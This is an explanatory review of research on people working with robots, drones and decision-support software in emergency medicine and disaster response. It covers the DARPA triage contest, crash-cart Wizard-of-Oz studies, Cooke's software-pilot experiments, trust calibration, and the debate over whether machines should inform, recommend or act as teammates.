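# Human-autonomy teamwork under time pressure in healthcare and disaster response

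## How people and autonomous partners work together in emergencies

In human-autonomy teamwork, people work with machines that choose some of their own actions. Its ideas come largely from research on military crews and on people who supervise automated equipment. In emergency medicine and disaster response, nurses, doctors, paramedics and rescuers work with robots, drones and software advisers, and may have minutes or seconds to act.

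### A resuscitation room and a disaster site

*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo et al., 2025) describes a fifteen-minute exercise at a medical training event. Nine or ten hospital staff treat a remote-controlled mannequin that breathes, bleeds and cries, and represents a twelve-month-old boy. The shunt that drains fluid from the boy's brain has failed, and partway through the exercise his heart stops. The team should begin chest compressions within 30 seconds. It must also work out, without paperwork, whether a do-not-resuscitate order applies, while an actor playing a relative interrupts with questions.

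The room also holds a crash cart, a cabinet on wheels in which hospitals keep emergency drugs and equipment. Hospitals stock their carts differently, so people in a hurry search through the drawers. This cart has a loudspeaker and lights, which a physician assistant standing nearby controls from a tablet. In one version of the exercise, the loudspeaker plays a question about which item someone needs, a nurse says "epinephrine", and the loudspeaker plays the drawer number. In another version, the lights on the right drawer blink. The clinicians do everything else, from the first examination to the conversation with the family.

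People and autonomous partners divide the work differently at a mass-casualty site. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the simulated disaster in the final of a robotics contest that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held in November 2026. In the scenario, a tornado has just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some are trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some are slumped in cars, and others are wandering and asking for help.

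When medics and machines work together under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones take off first, and the medics and ground robots follow. The medics carry phones that show where the casualties are, which of them are urgent, and who has severe bleeding or trouble breathing. The machines must make these judgments without human help. They may not touch a casualty or clear rubble, so the medics do all the treatment. A crew at the launch area can steer or stop the robots but may not correct a judgment about a casualty.

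The machines also divide the work among themselves. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system in which a drone photographs the site from above and software gives each person it detects an identity number. Wheeled robots then go to these people's locations. They record heart and breathing rates for ten to fifteen seconds, capture injuries on camera, play instructions through a loudspeaker and pick up any reply with a microphone. Responders see a map with an icon for each person, coloured by how badly hurt they are.

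### Partners, teams and degrees of autonomy

The icons on that map show the results of triage, which DARPA describes as quickly assessing patients to find out who needs care first. Triage matters most when patients far outnumber the people who can treat them, because time spent with one patient keeps others waiting.

An autonomous partner is a robot, drone or software agent that chooses some of its own actions while working with people on a shared task. A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one such partner whose tasks depend on each other. This mutual dependence distinguishes a team from a person using equipment. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* notes that a soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither is a team member. Several people who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. By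 this test, a cart that only gives drawer numbers may not qualify as a teammate. A drone comes closer if its map determines where the medics walk and its software takes in what they find there.

Writers disagree about what distinguishes automation from autonomy or AI. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines automation as dependent on outside control, and an autonomous system as one that determines its own actions. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, distinguishes AI from automation by whether the system has learned patterns from data. Under this definition, a device that delivers chest compressions by a fixed procedure is automation. A system can meet one paper's criterion without meeting the other's. For example, a robot with hand-written rules can pick its own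 route through rubble without having learned from data, and a language model that has learned from data may sit idle until someone asks it something.

Two questions that the National Academies committee takes from earlier work are more useful in practice than a single label: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? For example, the Pennsylvania robots' software assessed injuries by itself, but a person had to trigger the vital-sign measurements once a robot was in the right place.

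How much a partner may do with its judgment is separate from how independently it judges. If a casualty is bleeding heavily, a partner that informs reports the bleeding and the location. A partner that recommends also says that the medics should go to this casualty first. A partner that acts on approval assigns the casualty to the first evacuation vehicle once a medic agrees, and one that acts alone makes the assignment without asking. Delegation means letting a partner make and carry out decisions without approval of each one. The word "autonomous" tends to hide the difference between judgment and authority. The machines in the DARPA contest, for example, judge patients entirely on their own but have almost no authority over what happens to them.

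These distinctions can disappear in practice when time is short. The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group whose conditions for meaningful human control include time to engage with the system and enough understanding of the situation. A medic who taps "approve" after half a second, with both hands needed elsewhere, probably has neither, so the autonomous partner is in effect acting alone even though it formally requires approval.

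### What time pressure does to people

Time pressure means that a person has less time than they need to decide or act with normal care. It often comes with stress, but *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* lists the two separately, which makes sense because either can occur without the other.

Experienced people get faster largely by recognising what they see, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls recognition-primed decision making. A paramedic who decides this way matches the signs in front of her to a kind of case she knows, and the match suggests a course of action. She takes it unless something looks wrong, without comparing it with other options. This works well for someone who has seen many cases, but less well for a novice or anyone who has missed the sign that makes this patient different.

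People under pressure miss signs. Clinicians told Hou and colleagues about tunnel vision, in which people concentrate so hard on one urgent task that they stop noticing the rest of the scene. This reduces their situation awareness. Hou and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what is likely to come next. A paramedic might perceive that a patient's blood pressure is falling, comprehend this as a sign of hidden bleeding, and project that the patient will collapse before the ambulance reaches the hospital. If she is too absorbed in placing a drip to see the monitor, she can't work out the cause or foresee the collapse.

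Time pressure also makes it harder to check information. Ambulance crews have good reason to check what they hear, since 19 of the 25 clinicians described information that changes on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had responded to calls for abdominal pain and found cardiac arrests. But checking takes time away from treatment, and that loss matters more when time is short.

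Rehearsed skills hold up best under stress. "We all fall to the level of our training", one clinician said. Hou and colleagues relate this remark to an earlier experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues with paramedics in a simulated cardiac case. Under high stress, the paramedics kept up their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. If that pattern holds more widely, people who have not drilled with an autonomous partner will forget it when they need it.

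Hou and colleagues note that a demanding situation can sharpen attention when people judge that they have the resources to meet it. Researchers define workload similarly, as the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the person can supply. So a stream of messages that a rested team leader finds helpful may overwhelm a new nurse.

### Why teams repeat messages back

Teams under pressure also talk less. Regular ambulance partners told Hou and colleagues that they develop non-verbal signals, and that when a partner's attitude suddenly changes, they go along with it first and ask why later. They can do this because their shared training gives them similar expectations of each other. A new machine or an unfamiliar colleague on the night shift lacks this shared background.

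Emergency teams use closed-loop communication for messages that must not go wrong. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. Suppose a leader orders 0.1 milligram of epinephrine for an infant and the nurse hears 1 milligram. If the nurse only nods, the child may receive ten times the intended dose, but if the nurse repeats the number aloud, the leader can catch the mistake before anyone gives the drug. The repetition also makes clear who has taken the job, which matters when ten people in a room may each assume that someone else is doing it.

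The method takes a few seconds and adds more talk to an already noisy room. Teams that use it still make errors, and Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues list people speaking at the same time and distraught relatives among the causes.

An autonomous partner can easily leave the communication loop open by sending a message without confirming that anyone received it. A blinking drawer doesn't register whether anyone saw it, and a casualty icon may sit on a medic's phone for five minutes while the medic treats someone else. Designers can add a button or a spoken reply, and DARPA allows contestants to build medics' updates into their systems, but each acknowledgement gives a busy person another task. Who starts the exchange also matters. Teammates can push information by sending what someone needs before they ask, as when a cart plays a reminder that the next dose is due, but the message may arrive at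 a bad moment. They can also pull information by asking for it, as the nurse does when she names a drug, but this works only if someone thinks to ask.

### How researchers measure a team

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, used a seven-point scale for each item. Other researchers use a scale from 0 to 100, so a one-point difference can matter much more in one study than in another. The separate items are useful because a partner may reduce one kind of load while increasing another. But people answer from memory, and filling in the form takes time that emergency staff may not have. At the training event with the infant mannequin, participants had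 ten minutes between scenarios, and the researchers collected 45 workload forms from 115 people.

Trust scales measure how far people agree with statements about a partner, for instance that it is dependable. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the partner is at the task at hand, so a high score is not necessarily good. Overreliance means following the partner when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is a common cause of overreliance.

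Calibration is harder to measure than it sounds. If an adviser picks the right one of two treatments in 80 cases out of 100, a medic who always follows it gets 80 cases right. A second medic follows it in 80 cases and overrules it in 20, which looks like a perfect match. But if that medic chooses the 20 at random, they can expect to be right in only 68 cases, 64 when following the adviser and 4 when overruling it. Neither medic can tell the adviser's good advice from its bad. Researchers can't find out whether someone can from a questionnaire alone. They have to know when the autonomous partner was wrong and look at what the person did in those cases.

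Task scores measure what the team achieved, such as the minutes until treatment or the number of patients in the right category, and they depend on what the scorer chooses to count. In DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half of the joint score for medics and machines comes from how well the machines locate and triage casualties, 20% from the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat in time, and the rest from evacuation decisions. Running the machines autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario earns 15 bonus points. Such a score can rank competing systems, but finding out whether the medics needed the machines would require running the same scenario without the machines.

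Physiological signals could measure trust without interrupting anyone. Chen and colleagues mention heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) and brain activity as indicators. But these signals are hard to interpret. A nurse's heart may race because she is overwhelmed or because she has just done two minutes of chest compressions, and her pulse doesn't show whether she trusts the cart in either case.

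The setting in which researchers take measurements also matters. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review that found most of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams took place in laboratories.

### When a hidden person plays the machine

The physician assistant behind the crash cart is an example of the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the autonomous partner. This method lets researchers try out a partner before anyone has built one. The operator usually follows a protocol so that the partner behaves the same way for every group. In the laboratory study from *Help or Hindrance*, the operator blinked one drawer's lights three times to show where an item was, and all the drawers' lights three times as a medication reminder. Spoken prompts were also short, and the medication reminders came at fixed intervals.

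Such a study can give good evidence about how people react to a given behaviour, such as whether they notice a light, whether speech interferes with their own talk, and whether they welcome a reminder. Because these findings are about people, they should carry over to a real machine that behaves the same way.

Because a person operates the robot, the method can't show whether a real machine would behave the same way. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues chose trained physician assistants as operators partly to demonstrate "ideal" robot behaviour. Such an operator can pick out a nurse's request amid shouting and guess what she meant if she used the wrong word. Developers would have to build these abilities into a machine, and it might make odd mistakes that no clinician would. But an operator who has to look up an item in a catalogue and then find the right button may well be slower than software.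 Either way, the results provide little evidence about how often a finished product would fail or how trust would develop over months of use.

Researchers can also stage failures. *RFM-HRI* (2026) reports on a crash cart, controlled by a hidden operator, that failed in planned ways while participants searched its drawers. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to a fault, but the researchers decide which faults occur and how often. The participants were not clinicians and the drawers held stand-in items, so no patient was at risk when the cart failed.

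### Four views of the partner

People who design and study autonomous partners disagree about what role the partners should have. Some want a team member that has its own role, works towards the team's goals and adjusts to what the others are doing. Others want an informant that supplies facts and leaves every decision to people. A third group would delegate certain decisions entirely, because they believe these decisions are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each one. A fourth group wants an assistant that detects strain in the people around it and adjusts its behaviour in response. This kind of partner is called adaptive, while an adaptable partner changes only when a person tells it to.

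The four views assume different things about how people behave under time pressure. Keeping decisions with people makes sense if they continue to weigh the machine's advice, but much less sense if they accept it without checking. Delegation depends on the machine's errors being rare, or on somebody noticing them in time. A machine that acts as a team member or an adaptive assistant has to communicate with people, and this may or may not save more effort than it takes. For all four views, the most basic test is to compare the joint team with the same people working without the machine.

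## The case for treating the partner as a team member

Emergency workers depend on one another. A medic can't go to the most urgent casualty until someone has found and assessed the casualties, and an ambulance can't leave until someone has decided who goes in it. Researchers call a person's own job taskwork and the coordination around it teamwork. The case for treating an autonomous partner as a team member is that this kind of work requires it to be good at both.

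Suppose a drone's software detects every casualty correctly but sends each detection to all the medics. Three medics may run to the same man while a woman in the next street gets no help. To prevent this, the software would need a record of which medics are free and where each is heading.

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes people and autonomous machines as peers who each have their own expertise and the authority to act, and contrasts this with a supervisor directing subordinates.

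### Where a team does its thinking

One long-standing explanation of good teamwork is that members have shared mental models, meaning they understand the task and each other's roles similarly enough to predict what the others will do and need. A nurse who expects the leader to order a second dose of epinephrine can prepare it before the order comes. On this account, the team's knowledge is held by its individual members, and researchers can study it by testing each person.

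In *Team Cognition as Interaction*, Cooke (2015) sets out her theory of interactive team cognition, in which a team thinks by interacting, so researchers should measure the interactions between members. Suppose the relative in the resuscitation exercise tells one nurse about a do-not-resuscitate order. The team can't act on it until the nurse tells the leader. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) argue in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that a team can have all the knowledge it needs, properly distributed, and still fail for lack of such exchanges.

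One of their experiments gives this some support. Twenty crews of three flew simulated aircraft missions. After the first and fifth missions, each member rated how closely pairs of terms, such as "altitude" and "zoom", were related. The crews' scores and coordination improved over the missions, but the members' ratings did not become significantly more alike. However, the test was crude, and the researchers had to drop some pairs because of a mistake in the word list, so the test may have missed knowledge that the crews had come to share.

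The idea also appears in disaster research. *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020) treats team cognition as a means of coordinating a disaster response, and cites investigations of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Challenger accident in which teams coordinated worse as the mental demands on them grew. If that is the usual pattern, people will have the least attention to spare for a partner that is hard to work with when they most need its help.

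### A software pilot in a crew of three

The team-member view grew out of aviation research. Cooke's laboratory had long studied three-person crews who fly a remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets on the ground, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a software agent that could replace one member of the crew.

Each crew member depends on the other two. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the speed and altitude limits at the next target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees with the photographer on the height and speed needed for a usable picture. The photographer then tells both of them whether the picture is good, so they know whether they can move on. The crew communicates by typed message during 40-minute missions that usually have 11 or 12 targets.

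Because the steps have a proper order, the researchers can score coordination from the times of the messages alone. If the navigator's information arrives at time I, the negotiation takes place at time N and the photographer's feedback comes at time F, the score for that target is

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If information comes at 0 seconds, negotiation at 60 and feedback at 180, the score is 180/120, or 1.5. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at 0 seconds and the navigator's information arrives at 60, the score drops to 120/180, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means that the pilot and photographer were settling the flight details before they had the information they needed.

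In the main experiment, Cooke and colleagues compared three kinds of pilot, each working with a novice navigator and a novice photographer. In ten crews the pilot was the software agent, which ran on about 2,400 rules within a computer model of human memory and attention. In another ten it was a third novice, recruited in the same way as the other two. In the last ten it was an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for asking the others for information at the right time.

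| Pilot | Team score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets | Rated coordination (1–5) | Status updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | 293 | 608 | 820 | 2.25 | 14.9 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 866 | 2.26 | 19.3 |
| Expert | 398 | 854 | 939 | 3.17 | 25.5 |

The first three scores start from 1,000 points and lose points for faults. Crews with the agent did not score significantly differently from crews with a novice pilot (p = 0.178), and the researchers describe the two as performing equally well. With ten crews in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Crews with the agent took longer at each target to get a good picture, and this difference was statistically significant.

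The agent's score is the best evidence in the experiment for the team-member view. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the agent averaged 889, well above the novices' average, but with human crewmates it averaged only 608. So a partner can do its job well with software partners and badly with people. Part of the drop, however, came from breakdowns. On four missions the agent stopped interacting, even when people sent it clear and well-timed messages, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices' did.

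The crews also exchanged information differently. Novice crews asked about each other's status 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the last, and the expert's crews also asked less over time. Cooke and colleagues see this as a sign of a maturing team, whose members increasingly offer information before anyone asks for it. Crews with the agent showed no such decline, asking 5.5 of these questions in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) trace the problem to the agent's design. The agent could request what its own task required, but it had very little information about the other two jobs, so it did not give the navigator and photographer what they needed in time.

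Both publications summarise the result as more pulling than pushing in the crews with the agent. The published counts don't show this clearly, since those crews averaged about 15 status updates and fewer than six questions about status. Demir and colleagues also report that the all-human crews did more of both. It is safer to conclude that crews with the agent pushed and pulled less information than all-human crews and changed little with practice.

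The crews' results differed more when they faced obstacles. When an unplanned target appeared, the expert's crews had about four times the odds of dealing with it that novice crews had, and about seven times the odds of crews with the agent. The difference between novice and agent crews was not significant. Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) measured how much each crew reorganised itself when conditions changed in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*. They counted the different arrangements of the crew's messages, controls and aircraft. Crews with the agent changed little in any of the three. Novice crews changed how they flew and used the controls but not how they communicated, while the expert's crews changed all three.

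A second measure, determinism, captures how regular a crew's communication is. The researchers record who sent a message in each minute of a mission and calculate how much of the pattern repeats in longer runs, from 0% for no repetition to 100% for perfect repetition. In Demir and colleagues' three example crews, the figure was 52% with the agent, 47% with the expert and 34% with a novice. They argue that good teams fall between rigidity and disorder, and flexible crews also did better in a later experiment with injected failures. But silence can also produce a high figure, and in the crew with the agent, the repeating stretches were often periods when nobody was writing.

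The expert's crews are the most encouraging part of this work. One member, the experimenter, asked for the right thing at the right time and appears to have made two novices better at sharing information with each other. In principle, a machine could fill that role. But the experimenter also flew better than the novice pilots, so coordination can't fully explain these crews' results.

Unlike emergency teams, these crews consisted mostly of students and communicated by typing. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, which would be a long time during a cardiac arrest. The agent needed messages in a set template because it couldn't handle ordinary wording, a limit that language models have since largely removed. Its other main problem was that it didn't know which teammate was waiting for what, and better language ability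 doesn't solve that.

### When the machine performs as well as a person

A poor agent makes a crew worse partly through its own poor performance, so researchers have to hold performance equal to find out whether people work differently with a machine simply because it is a machine. In the experiment with 20 crews, Cooke and colleagues had a human participant act as the pilot in every crew but told half the crews that the pilot was a computer. Those crews gave more suggestions (696 in total, against 511 in the other crews), liked their pilot better and reported less workload by the last mission, while team scores were almost the same in both groups.

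The 2016 report of this experiment lists no significant difference in planning, but in the later summary by Demir and colleagues, crews told that their pilot was human planned more and processed targets more efficiently. It is also unclear how many people in the "computer" crews believed that their pilot was a computer. When asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected a human pilot, 90% of the navigators and photographers in these crews said yes, although the question itself may have suggested that the pilot was human.

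Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, brought the same question closer to disaster response. Pairs of young adults searched a virtual building for victims, with fires in some of the rooms. One, the mission commander, led the search and recorded where the victims were. The other, the safety officer, watched a gas reading and judged whether an area was safe to enter. A navigator told them which way to go. Each pair did five three-minute searches with a researcher posing as a participant in the navigator role, and five with a virtual robot that a researcher controlled from behind a curtain. Both navigators gave the same prompts.

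Commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (p = 0.01, d = 0.69). Safety officers, who had little to do with the navigator, showed no significant difference, and neither role reported significantly less trust in the team as a whole. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 fewer victims with the robot to about 0.25 more. The study therefore does not establish that the robot made no difference, and in a real building one victim would matter a great deal. Ratings of mental effort, based on a single question, barely changed.

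Two features of the design complicate the trust result. Before the searches, both participants spent five to ten minutes introducing themselves and planning a picnic with the researcher who would play the human navigator. Spenceley and Mehta describe no such introduction to the robot, so the commanders may have preferred someone they had met. Both navigators spoke only when a participant asked for suggestions, so neither could volunteer a warning or step in when the commander looked lost. This leaves out much of what Cooke's group means by teamwork.

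Teams with the robot paused for longer (6.16 seconds against 1.02, p < 0.001), but the paper defines a pause in two nearly opposite ways. In the methods it is time when the team stopped communicating, and in the results it is time when the team stopped moving in order to talk and plan. Only longer pauses of the second kind would suggest that the robot gave people more to discuss.

### What the brain measurements can bear

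Spenceley and Mehta also recorded electrical activity from both participants' scalps, using 32 electrodes each. One measure was the strength of theta waves, which repeat four to seven times a second. Researchers associate theta at the front of the head with mental workload, and theta towards the back and side, near a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, with social thinking. Frontal theta did not differ between the two kinds of team. Theta at one electrode on the right side of the commander's head was weaker with the robot (p = 0.01), and Spenceley and Mehta conclude that working with a robot affected the commanders' social thinking. A result from one electrode is limited evidence for this, and the weaker theta could have other causes.

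The other measure concerned synchrony between the two people's brains. Its name is the weighted phase lag index, and it asks whether one signal consistently runs ahead of the other. At each moment the calculation gives a number, the imaginary part of the signals' cross-spectrum, that is positive when one signal leads and negative when it lags. The index is

Φ = |average of these numbers| / average of their absolute values

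Readings of +2, +2, +2 and +2 give an index of 1, because the same signal always leads. Readings of +2, −2, +2 and −2 average to zero, so the index is 0. Signals that rise and fall at the same instant contribute nothing, which removes some false matches.

Synchrony was slightly higher with the robot at several electrodes. At the most consistent site, on the left near the temple, the index rose from 0.373 to 0.382. The researchers report six results below p = 0.05 but did not correct for the number of comparisons. If they tested all 32 electrodes in four frequency bands and once across all bands, they ran 160 tests, and about eight would fall below that threshold by chance alone. The result near the temple is harder to dismiss because its p-value was 0.001.

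Teams with more synchrony overall also found fewer victims, and synchrony accounted for about 18% of the variation. Spenceley and Mehta suggest that working with a robot imposes a burden that questionnaires don't detect. But struggling teams may equally have spent more time attending to the same things, which would raise synchrony without the robot being the cause.

Even the number of teams is uncertain. The methods section gives 42 participants in 21 teams, but the abstract gives 22 teams. The breakdown by sex adds up to 22, and the statistics for victims found also fit that number. One team more or less would probably not change the trust result, but it could make brain measurements with p-values just under 0.05 non-significant. The researchers call the study exploratory and accept that some participants may have guessed that a person was controlling the robot. Their conclusion that robots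 fundamentally change a team, whatever the robots can do, goes well beyond this evidence.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

Critics accept that machines must coordinate with people but object to what the word "teammate" implies. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what it calls the Basic Compact. People who work together agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a joint aim even when doing so sets back their own immediate goals somewhat. They must also be predictable, let others redirect them, maintain their shared knowledge and tell the rest if they can no longer do their part.

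By this standard the software pilot was a bad teammate on the four missions when it stopped responding. Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such an agreement, though some might one day take part as a young child or a novice does. Language models have weakened the technical part of their argument, because they can follow loosely worded requests and report their own progress. The part about commitment is harder to answer with better software, because a machine can signal that it accepts a role but has nothing to lose if the patient dies.

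The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human Centered AI* that only humans are legally and morally liable. If a crash cart prompts for a drug at the wrong time, someone at the hospital or the manufacturer has to answer for it, and calling the cart a colleague could obscure that responsibility. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from one of his books, he proposes the term "tele-bots" instead, to stress that people control the devices.

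He also has a practical worry, quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to copy human abilities when they could be exploiting what computers do differently. For example, a drone that detects heat through smoke is useful to a rescuer because no human colleague can do that. Some critics also expect people to reject robot teammates because a machine without a humanlike understanding of events or a sense of self will not keep their trust.

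Defenders of the word reply that it describes what the machine does. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, defines the field by technology that works with people on taskwork and teamwork functions, and the definition doesn't mention moral standing. Search dogs make the reply more convincing. A handler and a dog depend on each other to find a buried person, and each has to read the other's signals, yet nobody would hold the dog responsible for a missed victim. Team members also don't need equal authority. A nurse who carries out the leader's orders during a resuscitation is still on the team. The defenders' case is therefore stronger without McNeese's claim that people and machines interact as peers.

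Some practical worries remain, because people respond to labels whatever researchers mean by them. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found in an experiment with 56 people that telling them they were interdependent with a computer led them to affiliate with it as a team. The aircraft crews who thought their pilot was a computer liked it better and gave it more suggestions. According to SF Magazine, the information scientist Lionel Robert warns that people who treat robots as peers may become attached to them and misuse them, or expect them to take responsibility. A nurse who thinks of the cart as the colleague in charge of timing might stop watching the clock herself, although none of these experiments tested that.

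An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggests "co-pilot" as a compromise. The human pilot assigns tasks to the co-pilot, can withdraw them, and keeps final responsibility for the flight. This arrangement keeps the dependence Cooke's group cares about without the equality Shneiderman objects to.

For people who build and buy these systems, whether the machine can coordinate matters more than what it is called. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that designers must plan from the start for people to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. A medic could check both during a drill by asking where the drone is going and then sending it somewhere else.

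## The case for a partner that informs and leaves the decision to people

Shneiderman's point that only humans are liable also supports a narrower role for the machine. On this argument, clinicians who are accountable for a decision should make it themselves, and the machine should gather, combine and display the information they need. A second argument is that clinicians notice things that sensors miss. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 13 of the 25 ambulance clinicians said that AI lacks the judgement, empathy or feel for a scene that their work requires. For example, a paramedic entering a flat may notice that the patient looks frightened of the man who keeps answering for her, which a blood-pressure cuff does not record.

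### Answers or evidence

Recommendation-driven support offers people an answer, such as "give blood", often with reasons, while information-driven support helps them work out the answer themselves. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for a version of information-driven support he calls hypothesis-driven, in which the person picks a possible answer and the machine shows the evidence for and against it.

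Miller gives the example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The software narrows them to three, and the doctor asks about one, basal cell carcinoma. The display lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (the lesion's uneven shape, itchiness and recent colour change). The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way, whereas a recommendation-driven tool would name one diagnosis and give reasons for it.

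Miller argues that a recommendation gives the doctor the machine's reasoning to judge as well as the patient's condition, and can fix her attention on one answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Recognition-primed decisions also start from a first idea, so a tool that shows evidence against that idea could fit how experienced paramedics already think.

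Miller recommends the approach for decisions that are rare, fairly important and slow enough to leave time for exploring options. Most decisions in a resuscitation don't leave that time. Miller also doubts that the approach would reduce mental load.

Early experiments gave the idea some support. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately and relied on the machine less with hypothesis-driven support than with recommendations, though they ignored good information slightly more often. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports that when airline pilots had to divert a flight, support centred on recommendations kept them from thinking beyond the system's options. Continuous information helped them reason from the situation to an option. But when a flight suddenly became abnormal, they tended to revert to starting with the machine's suggestion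 and checking it.

### An alert that clinicians ignore

For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six clinicians whose hospital uses software that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. All six had come to ignore the score. An emergency physician said that following it would put her department three or four hours behind, because the software depends on test results that aren't available when a patient arrives. She already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour, and staff had to respond to alerts about patients they were already treating.

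An earlier and more accurate alert would resolve these complaints. Zhang and colleagues also see a more basic problem in the software's focus on the final diagnosis. Clinicians want help with the steps before it, such as choosing tests. The team's prototype forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the forecast is. It then ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most and shows doctors how a possible result would change the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes similar simulations of how a patient might fare.

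Clinicians who tried the prototype liked it, but the study did not measure whether they made better diagnoses. Ranking tests is also a recommendation, though about what to find out rather than what to conclude. So a designer still has to choose which decisions the machine should leave to people.

### From dispatch to handover

Hou and colleagues asked the clinicians to imagine an AI system that was always right and say where they would want it. The answers are therefore better evidence of where clinicians want help than of what they would accept from a system that makes mistakes. The researchers relied partly on their own expertise to assign the suggestions to stages of a call.

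The suggestions for dispatch and the drive to the scene were transcripts of radio and telephone speech, automatic records of when things happened, and a check on the crew's work. Some agencies already use AI to interpret what callers say, but one clinician complained that it asks only a few basic questions.

Clinicians suggested few uses of AI for arrival and first contact with the patient, beyond transcripts, time records and protocol reminders. Hou and colleagues explain that AI would struggle to interpret a scene and that clinicians must be fully in charge when they first meet a patient. That is plausible, but clinicians' few suggestions are weaker evidence against using AI at these stages than an explicit refusal would be.

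Demand was highest during assessment, treatment and the drive to hospital, where ten of the eleven kinds of support apply, including help with reading heart traces, calculating doses and following rarely used protocols. (According to the paper's design advice, clinicians rarely imagined AI during assessment and treatment on the scene, but the paper's table contradicts this.) At the hospital, crews have to report from memory what they found and did, so transcripts and time records would help again. The eleventh kind of support was help with writing the report afterwards.

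Some of the uses clinicians wanted go beyond informing to recommending, such as suggesting possible diagnoses or showing the next step in a protocol. Their objections were mostly about control and reliability. Nineteen worried about errors and invented answers, and 11 about losing professional autonomy. One paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Nine expected people, especially newer staff, to rely on AI too much and lose skills. Four thought using it could take too long, particularly if they had to check its output against another source.

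Nine participants raised concerns about liability. If the AI picks the wrong protocol, one said, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". Trauma physicians described the opposite risk in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). If the hospital keeps the AI's recommendations on file, a doctor who overrules one may have to defend that choice in court. A recommendation can thus reduce a doctor's authority while leaving the doctor fully responsible. Mastrianni and colleagues want hospitals to set out staff's legal protections before adopting such tools. A partner that only informs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a lawyer could also ask why a doctor ignored a blood pressure displayed in red.

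### An experiment with trauma clinicians

Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital about a system to support blood transfusion decisions. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend interventions, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind its output. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 35 providers, including surgeons and physicians, from six health systems. It compared information alone with information plus recommendations.

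Each participant decided, for 12 cases based on real injured children, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose cases in which a statistical model rated one of the two decisions as borderline. A voice recording, which lasted 91 seconds on average, gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants could answer until 30 seconds after the recording ended, and a clock on the screen counted down.

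In three cases participants had no AI support. In three others, a display added each finding as the voice reported it, highlighted abnormal results and used colour to show whether vital signs were changing. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each intervention when the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. The researchers excluded one person's answers because of technical problems, leaving 816 decisions.

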